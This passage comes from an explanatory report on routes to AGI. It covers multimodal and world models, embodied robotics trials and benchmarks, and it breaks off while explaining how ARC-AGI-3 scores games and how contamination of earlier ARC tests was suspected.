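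A newer approach is to train a single model on several types of data from the start. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that the company announced on 1 September and trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. Atlas combines its inputs in one context and generates what comes next, including up to a minute of video. It can also reconstruct a real place in 3D from one or more photographs.

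### Spiegel's case against the multimodal route

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argued in 2025 that joining modalities will not produce AGI. His essay, The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, makes an argument with roughly these steps:

1. AGI must be general across all domains, including physical problems such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food.
2. Symbols cannot fully represent many of these problems. Two people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, but nobody can wash dishes that way. Such tasks require some physical conception of the world.
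3. Skill with text does not show that a model has such a conception, because rules about symbols could produce the same text.
4. Adding images and actions does not supply it, because current methods build the modalities separately and lose many of the connections between them.
5. Researchers should therefore start from a system that interacts with an environment, and let the differences between reading, seeing and moving emerge as it learns.

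Spiegel concludes that the multimodal strategy is "sure to fail in the near term".

Step 1 is a choice of definition, and several existing definitions contradict it. Morris and colleagues treat physical abilities as optional, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their ten abilities. Someone who uses either framework could accept the rest of Spiegel's argument and still call a system AGI.

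Spiegel illustrates step 3 with the sentence "The fridge is in the apple", which is grammatical but absurd to anyone who knows how big fridges and apples are. A system that has never seen either could still avoid the sentence by learning a special grammar rule that lets apples go in fridges but not the reverse. With enough text, it could learn such a rule for every case. Spiegel conjectures that language models work roughly this way. Their training rewards only correct prediction of the next token, so if something easier to learn than a world model predicts tokens well enough, the model will probably learn that instead.

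But a world model is sometimes easier to learn. A vocabulary of 10,000 nouns gives about 100 million ordered pairs, and memorising what fits inside what would take a separate rule for each pair. Storing a rough size for each noun takes only 10,000 numbers and a way to compare them, and it also covers pairs that never occur in the training text. A table of sizes is much simpler than a physics simulator, but it is still information about the world. Spiegel's two explanations are therefore the ends of a range, and a network with limited capacity and a lot of text to predict is likely to do better by moving some way from memorised rules towards a model.

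Results in mathematics do not refute step 2, because work like OpenAI's on Navier–Stokes takes place entirely in symbols, as a game of Othello can. These results, and the rules that Astra wrote down for unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3, are harder to reconcile with another of Spiegel's claims, that models copy finished human concepts and get weaker as tasks move away from their training data.

Step 4 is a good argument against the early method of matching pictures to captions. One picture has many correct captions, and many different movements can carry out one instruction, so pulling each pair towards a single point misrepresents how the two are related. Spiegel accepts that newer models avoid this problem, but argues that they still rely on separate decoders to fill in the details, so "meaning" may differ between modalities.

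V-JEPA 2 is a good test of this objection, because Assran and colleagues joined a video encoder that had never processed language to a language model. The combination had the best results for its size on several tests of questions about video, including 84.0% on PerceptionTest, so joining separate parts evidently transfers a good deal. But it scored only about 37–45% on harder tests of how events unfold over time, so Spiegel's objection could still be right. Atlas is harder to fit into the argument, because Spiegel recommends processing images, text and video with one perception system, and World Labs has built something close to that, although Atlas does not move a body.

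Step 5 depends on data, and Spiegel argues that scaling up an embodied system would take recordings of physical interaction that do not exist. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, agrees that robots will not produce internet-scale data in the foreseeable future, but proposes extracting as much physical knowledge as possible from internet video and then adapting it with a small amount of robot data. V-JEPA 2 was trained on over a million hours of internet video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings, and could then control a robot arm on simple tasks. This result is evidence against the idea that interaction has to come first.

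### Three things called a world model

The idea of a world model goes back to at least 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry "working models" of the world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous".

The Shanghai team gives a useful formal version. An environment is in some state s at time t, an agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with probability

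P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The agent observes only part of the state. A world model in this sense has to infer the hidden state from the agent's observations and estimate how each possible action would change it. People use the term for at least three things that perform these two tasks to different degrees.

| | Predictor in an abstract space | Generator of explorable worlds | Structure inside a language model |
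|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel | Genie 3, Genie 4 | A network trained on Othello moves |
| Input | Video, sometimes with actions | A prompt and a user's actions | A list of earlier moves |
| Prediction | A summary of the missing or next part of a scene | The next video frame | The next move |
| Training target | The summary that an encoder makes of the real video | The real video | The move that actually follows |
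| Typical test | Planning, and surprise at impossible events | Whether the world stays consistent | Whether researchers can read the board from inside the network |

### Prediction in an abstract space

LeCun argues that predicting pixels is the wrong goal. If a camera films the corner of a room, the next frame may depend on whether someone outside the shot walks in, which the current frame does not show. He proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which an encoder summarises the scene as vectors and the system predicts only those vectors. The encoder can then drop unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree, and keep the path of a moving ball.

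Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. They first hid parts of video clips and trained a predictor to supply the vectors for the hidden parts. The training error was the distance between these predictions and the vectors that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computed from the full clip. After this stage, the model could fill in a scene but could not account for actions. The researchers then kept the encoder unchanged and trained a second predictor on the robot recordings to predict the vectors for the next frame from the current scene and a movement of the arm.

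To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, tries many possible movements in the predictor, and picks those whose predicted result comes closest to the goal. The arm makes the first movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats. Assran and colleagues took Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, trained it further on robot data, and compared its planning with V-JEPA 2's. On the same graphics card, V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds per movement and Cosmos needed four minutes, even though V-JEPA 2 considered ten times as many options. Predicting every pixel takes a lot of computation when an agent has to compare hundreds of futures. The comparison is a little unfair to Cosmos, since nobody had reported using it to control a robot before.

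JEPA training has an obvious shortcut. If the encoder gives every scene the same vector, prediction becomes perfect and useless, a failure that researchers call collapse. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, prevent it with a training error that has two parts:

error = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first part is the squared distance between the predicted vector ẑ and the actual vector z. The second is a penalty, scaled by λ, that grows as the vectors Z depart from an evenly spread, bell-shaped cloud. LeCun co-authored the paper. The model has only 15 million weights, and one graphics chip can train it in a few hours.

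Maes and colleagues also borrowed a test from research on infants, who look longer at events that should not happen. In three simulated environments, they measured the model's surprise, meaning the gap between what it predicted and what came next. Surprise rose sharply in all three when an object suddenly jumped to a random place. When an object changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. A model of physics should register more surprise at a jump than at a colour change, and this one did. But teleportation is about the crudest possible violation of physics, and the model was tested only in the environments it had trained on.

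Planning far ahead is harder because each prediction builds on the errors of the one before. Maes and colleagues list short planning horizons as a limitation. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports better results from a model that learns to predict and act at the same time. On tasks that require contact with objects, the success rate rose from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs to 89.7%. On long tasks it rose from 10.9% to 46.2%, so the new system still failed more than half the time.

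The Shanghai team partly disagrees with LeCun about pixels. They accept that perfect reconstruction is a poor goal, but value reconstruction as a way to check what a summary has left out. For example, Maes and colleagues trained a decoder to turn LeWorldModel's predictions back into pictures. The pictures kept the general layout of the scene but lost the exact angle of the robot's gripper, which can matter when a robot handles objects.

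### Generated worlds

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate video that a user can move around in. Genie 3, from August 2025, starts from a text prompt and produces 24 frames a second, each based on the prompt, the earlier frames and the user's latest action. It has no separate 3D map of the scene. If a user turns away from a tree and turns back, the tree is still there because the model uses the earlier frames. Parker-Holder and Fruchter put this visual memory at about one minute. They also report that the model supports few actions, has trouble with several agents in one scene, and can sustain sessions of only a few minutes.

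They also placed SIMA, an agent for virtual 3D settings, in the generated worlds and gave it goals. Genie 3 received only the agent's movements, not its goals, so it could not simply generate the intended outcome. This shows that an agent can use such a world, but not that it learned anything there that would work in a real place, which the "stepping stone" argument requires.

Google announced Genie 4 on 28 October 2026. It keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, adds sound and speech, and handles collisions and aerodynamics more realistically, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). Google still calls it experimental, and longer sessions can have visual inconsistencies.

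For complex events, Genie 4 works with a Gemini model that breaks the prompt into steps, monitors the scene and keeps it to those steps. This improves the generated worlds but makes them weaker evidence that Genie itself can predict physical events. If a glass falls and breaks because Gemini's plan included the break, the video does not show that Genie predicted it. Evaluators measuring physical prediction should turn Gemini off.

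Realistic appearance is a poor guide to what a model can do. The Shanghai team warns that a generator can produce striking video but be useless for control if it loses track of hidden objects or gets causes wrong. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* makes a related distinction between reconstructing a scene in space and time and having an internal model of how reality works. In discussions of AGI, "world model" usually means the internal model. Genie and Atlas could help an AI system acquire one, but a system that can generate a convincing kitchen may not be able to predict what would happen if someone left the tap running.

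### Structure inside a language model

The third meaning concerns models that nobody designed to simulate anything. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on lists of legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs. They trained it only to predict the next move and did not give it a board or the rules. The researchers could still work out the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. When they edited that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. This shows that the network uses the information about the board and does not merely contain it.

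Spiegel raises two objections in The Gradient. The first is that a list of Othello moves determines the board completely, whereas no description in words determines the complete state of a kitchen. The second is that the network relied on shortcuts. One was the rule that B4 must be empty if it does not come before A4 in the list of moves, which does not hold in every possible game.

The shortcuts and the internal board are compatible, because a network can build a usable picture of the board out of many rules that are each slightly wrong. Such a network would do well in ordinary games and fail in strange ones, so strange games are the ones worth testing. The objection about kitchens is stronger. The Othello experiment shows that, in a small world with perfect information, a network trained to predict symbols can form a model of whatever generates them. An experiment on a game cannot establish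 how much of the physical world a network can learn from ordinary text in this way.

### Tests of physical reasoning

A system can often answer a question about a video without understanding the events in it, because one answer is more likely or a single frame reveals it. The minimal video pairs (MVP) benchmark makes this harder by asking the same question about two nearly identical videos with different correct answers. A system gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so guessing between two options scores 25% on average. V-JEPA 2 with its language model scored 44.5%. Krojer and colleagues, who built the benchmark, found that people score about 93%.

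IntPhys 2, also from 2025, tests whether models can detect when a computer-generated scene breaks a basic physical rule, such as when an object vanishes while hidden behind another. Bordes and colleagues found that most models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, while people were almost always right.

| Test of V-JEPA 2 with a language model | Score |
|---|---|
| PerceptionTest | 84.0% |
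| TempCompass | 76.9% |
| MVP (both videos in a pair correct) | 44.5% |
| TOMATO | 40.3% |
| TemporalBench | 36.7% |

Scores vary so much across these benchmarks that a single headline score can mislead. Someone could quote PerceptionTest to present this system as good at physical reasoning, and a critic could quote TemporalBench. All these results are more than a year old, which is a long time in this field, so they cannot show that a model like Astra lacks physical understanding. A fair test would run the newest multimodal models, the newest JEPAs and a group of people on the same private set of videos.

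### LeCun's case and the reply to it

LeCun left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds world models (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), with a reported $1 billion in early funding, so he also has a commercial interest in his argument. He made his case at a computer vision conference in September 2026 (edited translation in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*). He grants that AI can write code, do mathematics and pass the bar exam, but he does not consider this intelligence, which he defines as the ability to learn new tasks quickly.

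Much of the case rests on LeCun's comparison of two amounts of data. All public text on the internet comes to about 30 trillion tokens of two or three bytes each, or nearly 10¹⁴ bytes. A child's two optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte per second. The translation says a four-year-old has been awake for 60,000 hours, which must be wrong because four years contain only about 35,000 hours. A more plausible 16,000 hours gives a total of about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, so LeCun's conclusion still holds that a small child has taken in as much data by eye as there is in all the public text on the internet.

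LeCun adds that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies with vast amounts of driving data have not built a car that can drive itself anywhere. He thinks the teenager already knows how the physical world behaves. He also argues that a language model does no reasoning while it computes a single token, and that writing out long chains of intermediate text only partly makes up for this. A system with a world model could instead try out several actions internally and choose the best.

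The byte count is the weakest part of LeCun's argument. He argues for JEPA on the grounds that most visual detail is unpredictable and not worth modelling, so most of the child's 10¹⁴ bytes should not count. Text is already filtered, since people mostly write down what they think matters. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still develop human intelligence, although they have touch, hearing and a body.

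A better reply is that LeCun's case against text does not apply to current frontier models, which take in images as well as text and are trained by reinforcement learning on the results of what they do. If a large multimodal model learns to predict the consequences of actions during training, it has a world model in the relevant sense, even if its designers don't call it one. The Othello network shows that this can happen in a small case. To rule it out for large multimodal models, LeCun needs his other claim, that a system cannot learn a world model by predicting tokens or pixels. The Shanghai team is right that only testing will settle that claim.

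The reply does not refute the driving example. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours draws on 17 years of experience, but a frontier model also starts with an enormous amount of training, and nobody has shown one learning a new physical skill that fast. LeCun has a good case that high scores on text do not establish physical understanding, but he has not shown that JEPA is the only way to achieve it.

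### What would show that a system has a world model

The best evidence that a system has a world model would be a correct prediction about an intervention unseen in training. Suppose an evaluator hides a weight at one end of a closed box, then shows the system someone sliding the box over the edge of a table until two-thirds of it hangs in the air. The box stays put. The evaluator then asks what will happen if someone turns the box round and slides it out equally far, and the correct answer is that it will fall. A system that has only learned how boxes usually look on tables has no basis for predicting different results for the two directions, while one that has inferred the hidden weight does. A few hundred such problems, kept private and also given to a sample of people, would be better evidence than any number of realistic generated videos.

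The same approach works for each of the three meanings, with different details:

- An abstract predictor should notice subtler violations than teleportation, such as a ball that rolls slightly too far, in environments it did not train on. Its plans should also keep working over many steps.
- A generated world should keep track of things out of sight. If a user starts filling a bath, leaves for longer than the model's visual memory and comes back, there should be water on the floor, without a second model directing the scene.
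- For a language model, researchers should be able to find the internal representation of a situation, change it, and see the answers change to match. This should also work in odd situations where common shortcuts fail.

A model could pass some of these tests and fail others, so an announcement that it "understands the physical world" should specify which ones it passed. The model's predictions should also be useful enough that an agent does better on unfamiliar tasks when it can consult them before acting.

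## Whether general AI needs a body: robotics as a stage

The last stage in the usual sequence is embodied AI, which acts through a robot or other body. People who think general AI has to reach this stage may be claiming that a system needs a body to acquire general intelligence, that physical skill is part of what general intelligence means, or that physical tasks are only the most convincing proof of it. Tan and Jaiswal (2023) defend all three claims in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, a short essay for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

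### Learning, meaning and proof

Tan and Jaiswal argue that AGI cannot emerge without a body because a sentence gives one interpretation of reality and leaves most of it out. For example, "Pork belly can be eaten" leaves unstated that the meat must be cooked and clean and that the eater's religion must allow it. Any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately depends on people having eaten bananas of that shade. Even abstract planning needs physical knowledge, since a robot cannot use a route if the ceiling is too low or the floor too weak.

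These examples show that general intelligence needs knowledge that came from bodies, but not that it needs a body of its own. People can learn from books that certain mushrooms are poisonous without eating them. The essay also defines embodiment as engagement with "a physical or virtual environment", so an agent that had only operated in a simulation would qualify. There is now evidence against the strong form of the claim. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controlled eight different robot setups without training for any of them. The model did badly on tasks that depended on precise contact, so text and images may still be a poor source of some physical knowledge.

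Tan and Jaiswal argue that the meaning of AGI should include physical action, because people most commonly hope for a general-purpose robot, and AGI that could not act in the world would be much less useful. They reject the objection that AGI means high-level learning, planning and reasoning, while motor control belongs to robotics. The same argument, they answer, would also exclude vision and language and leave only abstract reasoning, which decades of early AI research showed to be an oversimplification. This is a good reason not to narrow the definition to whatever machines can already do. But paralysis does not make a person less intelligent, so ordinary usage separates general intelligence from motor control.

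Published definitions of AGI differ on whether it must be able to do physical work. Neither Morris and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues require physical skill. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) defines its second level as AI that can fully replace people in real-world tasks, and the forecasting site Metaculus includes a robotics condition in one of its AGI questions.

The claim about proof does not depend on the other two. Since there is no agreed test for AGI, Tan and Jaiswal expect its recognition to depend on what persuades researchers. They predict that most researchers will not be fully convinced until an AI system controlling a robot has succeeded for a long time in live, uncontrolled conditions. Billions of people who could not pass a bar exam cope with such conditions every day, even though the physical world is unpredictable and does not pause or reset.

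This is a strong case for long tests in uncontrolled settings, but a weaker one for using robots. An AI system that ran an online shop for a year would also face changing conditions, unexpected problems and mistakes it could not undo. Anyone who rejects that test because it involves no physical work is disagreeing about the definition of AGI.

A further, practical reply to all three claims is that AI able to do all remote cognitive work would transform society even without a body. If a system could do anything a person can do from a laptop, at lower cost, it could write software, prepare accounts, process insurance claims and design experiments. It could also pay people to do the physical parts, so none of this would have to wait for better robots. This reply does not settle what AGI means, because a technology can change the world without meeting a definition, but it does show that clumsy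 robots are no reason to expect little change.

### Five levels of embodied AGI

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, set aside the question of whether AGI needs a body and ask how far robots are from being general. They define embodied AGI as embodied AI that interacts as humans do and performs diverse, open-ended real-world tasks with human-level proficiency. Their five levels imitate those for automated driving and use four dimensions:

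- the range of senses and outputs, including sound, speech and touch
- human-like cognition, which covers self-awareness, an understanding of social relationships, memory for skills, and updating old memories in the light of new experience
- real-time response, including the ability to take in new instructions while acting
- generalisation to new surroundings and new kinds of task

| Level | What the robot can newly do | Senses | Human-like cognition | Real-time response |
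|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | One task, such as grasping, in unfamiliar surroundings | Partial | No | No |
| L2 | Break an instruction into steps and combine skills from a fixed library | Partial | No | No |
| L3 | Quite different kinds of task, though not reliably when they are entirely new | Full | No | Partial |
| L4 | A broad range of tasks it has never seen | Full | Partial | Yes |
| L5 | Nearly anything people need day to day, with social understanding | Full | Yes | Yes |

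In 2025 Wang and Sun placed the field between L1 and L2. GraspVLA, for example, could grasp objects under new lighting and against new backgrounds but do nothing else. Helix, from the American robot company Figure, came close to L2 because it could divide an instruction into smaller tasks. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, performed better in new homes than on new kinds of task.

The levels assume that the four dimensions improve together, but they may not. Astra attempts many kinds of task on many robots, as an L3 system should, but it is far too slow for even partial real-time response. Specialised robot models tend to be fast but narrow. *From Screens to Scenes* (2025), a survey of robots in healthcare with its own five levels, concedes that a system may not fit neatly into one level. Oddly, a robot that could do every household job would also miss L5 if it lacked self-awareness.

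*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses a different scale, from L0 to L5. It describes only L0 and L1 as mature, and L1 covers isolated routines such as replaying a recorded movement in a factory. An announcement that a robot has "reached level 2" therefore means little unless it specifies the scale.

### From a camera image to a movement

Most current robot systems use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes in images and an instruction and produces movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the approach to Google's 2023 model RT-2. Google started with a language model that could already interpret images. Over 17 months, workers remotely controlled 13 robots to perform tasks such as picking up objects and opening drawers more than 130,000 times, and Google trained the model on the recordings.

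Software sent RT-2 a camera image and a question, such as what the robot should do to "move coke can to Taylor Swift". The model output a short string of numbers. Three gave the gripper's target position, three gave its angle, and one gave how far to open or close it. The robot moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated, perhaps dozens of times. The robot took the can to a photograph of Swift, although she appeared nowhere in the model's robot data. The model had learned about her from the internet and connected that knowledge to a movement.

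Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a more recent design from Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion weights, most of them in a vision-language model. A smaller attached network, the "action expert", produces a chunk of several movements at once, and the robot often carries out only the first part before the model looks again. Training makes the recorded movements as probable as possible by maximising the average of

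log π(a[t : t+H] | o[t−T : t], C)

Here a is the next H movements, o is the recent camera images and joint positions, and C is the prompt. The model learns a probability for each possible movement because there is often more than one good movement. If half the demonstrators grasped a mug by its left side and half by its right, a model that averaged their movements would hit the middle of the mug.

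Along with the instruction, Ai and colleagues included labels in the prompt for each recording's speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, which let the model learn from failures as well. In use, an operator asks for high quality and no mistakes. A separate world model can also add a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which shows where to hold a fridge door better than the words "open the fridge door" do.

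Walking robots also have a fast controller for balance. Engineers often call the slow planner System 2, the VLA model System 1 and the balance controller System 0. Astra can act as System 2 and send instructions to a VLA model, or it can skip the VLA model and send target positions itself.

### Trials in unfamiliar places

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) names generalisation as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity, because every home has different objects in different places. Two evaluations from autumn 2026 tested generalisation directly.

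*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLA models and three general-purpose models, including Astra, at 124 real sites such as offices, homes, food courts and factories. At each site an evaluator made up a feasible task using whatever was available. Two models then attempted it in turn on the same robot, and the evaluator did not know which was which.

Figure tested its Helix 2.5 system in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a tidying trial succeeded only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any trial failed if a person intervened even once for safety. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports 237 successes.

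The table also includes two tests that did not depend on unfamiliar places. In one, a second experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the VLA models first trained on the tasks. The other tested Astra on eight robot setups.

| Evaluation | Tasks | Trials | Success | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboColosseum, no training on the task | 5,699, made up on site | Two per task, one for each model | At most 13% for any model in any of six categories | Staff set up and judged each trial |
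| RoboColosseum, after training | 20, five for each of four robot types | Normally 25 per model and task | Best average 82%, 84% and 94% on robot arms; 0% on a humanoid | 100 remote-controlled demonstrations per task |
| Helix 2.5 | 3 chores | 420 | 56% | Staff placed the objects |
| Astra on eight robot setups | Grasping, folding, plugging in, searching and others | Few per task | 17 of 18 for moving rigid objects; 0 of 11 for inserting plugs | Written guidance, and an operator with an emergency stop |

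The gap between 13% and 56% comes mostly from how much of each test was unfamiliar. Figure had trained Helix 2.5 on all three chores in other places, so only the homes and the objects were new. In RoboColosseum the task was new as well, and some of the robots were cheap arms. Success across all models also fell with difficulty, from 30.7% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 to 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10.

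The humanoid's 0% is the most informative result in the table because the models failed at tasks the robot was physically able to do. People had steered the same robot through all five tasks to record the demonstrations.

Figure ran the test itself, so the results should be treated with some caution. It also published a useful comparison: without pre-training on recordings of human behaviour, the same system succeeded in only 9% of trials. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, posted four hours of video, but that is only about 34 seconds for each of the 420 trials, so the video probably shows only some of them. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry deny that the system generalises at all. That seems too strong if the homes really were new, but the test covered only three rehearsed chores, far fewer than general housework involves.

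### What a staged demonstration leaves out

In June 2026 a Chinese household robot in a model apartment fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes (Shen and Du, 2026, *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*). Figure also introduced Helix 02, the predecessor of Helix 2.5, with a four-minute task in a full-sized kitchen (OODA Loop, *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*).

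Demonstrations like these show that a robot can do something at least once, but they are very weak evidence of how often it succeeds. A robot that succeeds 9% of the time, like Figure's system without pre-training, has about a 90% chance of at least one success in 25 independent attempts, and one success is enough for a video. To estimate reliability, a viewer would need to know how many attempts the company made, who chose the room and the objects, whether the robot had practised there, and whether anyone was steering it.

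Companies often do not even disclose whether the robot in a video is acting by itself. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked a set of ten videos from robot makers. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as showing a robot acting by itself. One was partly labelled, five had no label, and Token Runner could not check the last one.

GigaAI, which makes the breakfast robot, has put a first batch of 100 into household testing. Publishing how many requests the robots received, how many jobs they completed and how often people intervened would provide much better evidence than another video.

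### Why physical skill may lag

**Data.** Recordings of robot movements are scarce and slow to make. RT-2's 130,000 examples took 17 months. This shortage is easing. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA model trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. Figure records people instead of robots, and 腾讯科技 reports that it now adds 35 minutes of data per second, which would come to about 50,000 hours a day. The rise from 9% to 56% suggests that such recordings help robots.

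Larger models tend to be more capable but take longer to respond. Wang and Sun note that the need for real-time control kept robot models such as π0.5 below 5 billion weights. Astra, by contrast, spent about 90% of each run on a humanoid deliberating, and one attempt at moving an object took over an hour.

Simulators hide this delay if they pause while the model computes. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports success rates above 95% on several simulated benchmarks, where Astra had access to demonstrations and could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The researchers then built a simulated apartment where time kept passing while Astra computed. Astra correctly chose to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but it did so about 90 seconds too late, after the egg had charred.

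**Reliability.** Some physical mistakes, such as spilling a drink, can't be undone the way a programmer can undo a bad edit. Small error rates also compound over a long task. A robot that puts away each toy correctly 96% of the time, with no second chances, will put away all of 14 toys only about 56% of the time. For the same reason, a modest improvement on each step can produce a large increase in completed tasks.

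Some robot failures come from hardware. One robot tried twice to collect flowers, but its torso overheated and ended both attempts. A single-armed robot failed to put a flower in a vase because its wrist camera could not see the opening. On a two-armed robot, Astra succeeded after moving the free arm until that arm's camera could see the vase. The supply of humanoids is still growing fast. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate of 16,500 shipped in the third quarter of 2026, up 347% from a year earlier.

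The best sign that the gap is closing may be that general-purpose models now rival specialised ones. In 901 direct comparisons, Nguyen and colleagues found that the general-purpose model, Astra, made more progress in 394 and the specialised VLA model in 265, with 242 ties. Astra was ahead by 11 percentage points on average. If this holds, as general-purpose models improve, they will also get better at controlling robots, without anyone collecting more robot data. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) have already used Astra to direct a humanoid around an unfamiliar kitchen by calling on ready-made skills such as walking and picking things up.

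Specialised models are also spreading to new machines. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a robot that had no laundry training, about as well as expert human operators did when they first tried it by remote control. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets other companies adapt its models with their own data.

But these are mostly single results, and a forecast needs a trend. RoboColosseum covers only 41 days. If someone repeats it in late 2027 with similar tasks and the best models still complete fewer than one in five, the case for rapid progress will look much weaker. Paying customers would provide another check. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids for a home-cleaning service. The company's costs would soon show how much human help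 the robots need.

### The effect on dates

A definition of AGI that includes both cognitive and physical work is met only when AI can do both. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will match people at all remote work by the end of 2028, and a 25% chance that, if it does, robots will match people at everyday physical work by the same date. The chance of meeting the combined definition is then 0.60 × 0.25, or 15%. Two people who agree on these numbers could still disagree about whether AGI is likely by then, because only one of them counts physical work.

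Capable robots could arrive years after AI that can do all remote work, though current results don't show how many. That AI could do much of the research and design that robotics needs, which would shorten the wait. It would still have to build the machines and test them in real homes and workplaces, where tests can't run faster than real time.

Whether the claims of September 2026 are right depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI must do everyday physical work at a human level, the trials show that Astra is not AGI. But a system could outperform people at "most economically valuable work", as OpenAI's charter requires, and still fail at a good deal of physical work.

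## What a benchmark score shows: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The most widely quoted number from Astra's launch was 99.9%, its score on a set of small puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. On the same day, the organisation that runs the benchmark also published a score of 62.7% for the same model and games. Both scores are genuine, and they differ because the model was run with different software around it. To interpret either score, a reader needs to know what the games require and what the percentage measures.

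### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, not by how skilled it already is. A developer can make a system skilled at one task by giving it enough practice, without making it any better at learning other tasks. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, similarly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

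No benchmark can test "any skill", so the foundation tests efficiency on a narrow sample of unfamiliar puzzles. It has changed the kind of puzzle twice.

| Version | What the test-taker does | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid | About 20% (2020 competition) | 53.5% (2024 competition) |
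| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, but with several rules at work in one puzzle | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 24% (2025 competition), 91.25% (2026 competition) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learns to play a game that comes without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The 2020 winner tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted. By 2024 the best entries used test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights while taking the test. ARC-AGI-2 was much harder than the first set of puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that people needed about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds, and that o3 solved 3% of the puzzles, compared with 53% of the first set. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition's top score in 2025 was 24%.

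For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation replaced static puzzles with interactive games to test whether a system can explore, set its own goals and plan, as well as infer rules. It also made the hidden games deliberately unlike the published ones, because it believed that AI companies had trained, by accident or on purpose, on material close to the two earlier tests. A company can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation's evidence is a line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received only grids of numbers, but it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, and the prompt had not mentioned them. This shows that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, but not that it included the answers to the hidden ones.

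### How a game works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games. The foundation published 25 of them as a demonstration, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and keeps another 55 for its competition. A game goes like this:

1. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, with no instructions and no stated goal.
2. The player chooses an action. A game offers some selection from five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts.
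3. By acting and watching, the player works out which coloured patches are objects and what each action does to them.
4. The player also has to guess what counts as winning.
5. The player plans a series of moves, carries it out, and revises the plan if something unexpected happens.
6. Winning opens a harder level that builds on what the earlier ones taught.

The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would not help. They also aimed to make every level except the easy opening ones hard enough that random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries.

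### How the score works

Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, it ranked the people who completed that level by how many actions they took and used the middle one as the human baseline. If the baseline is h actions and an AI system takes a actions, the system's score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

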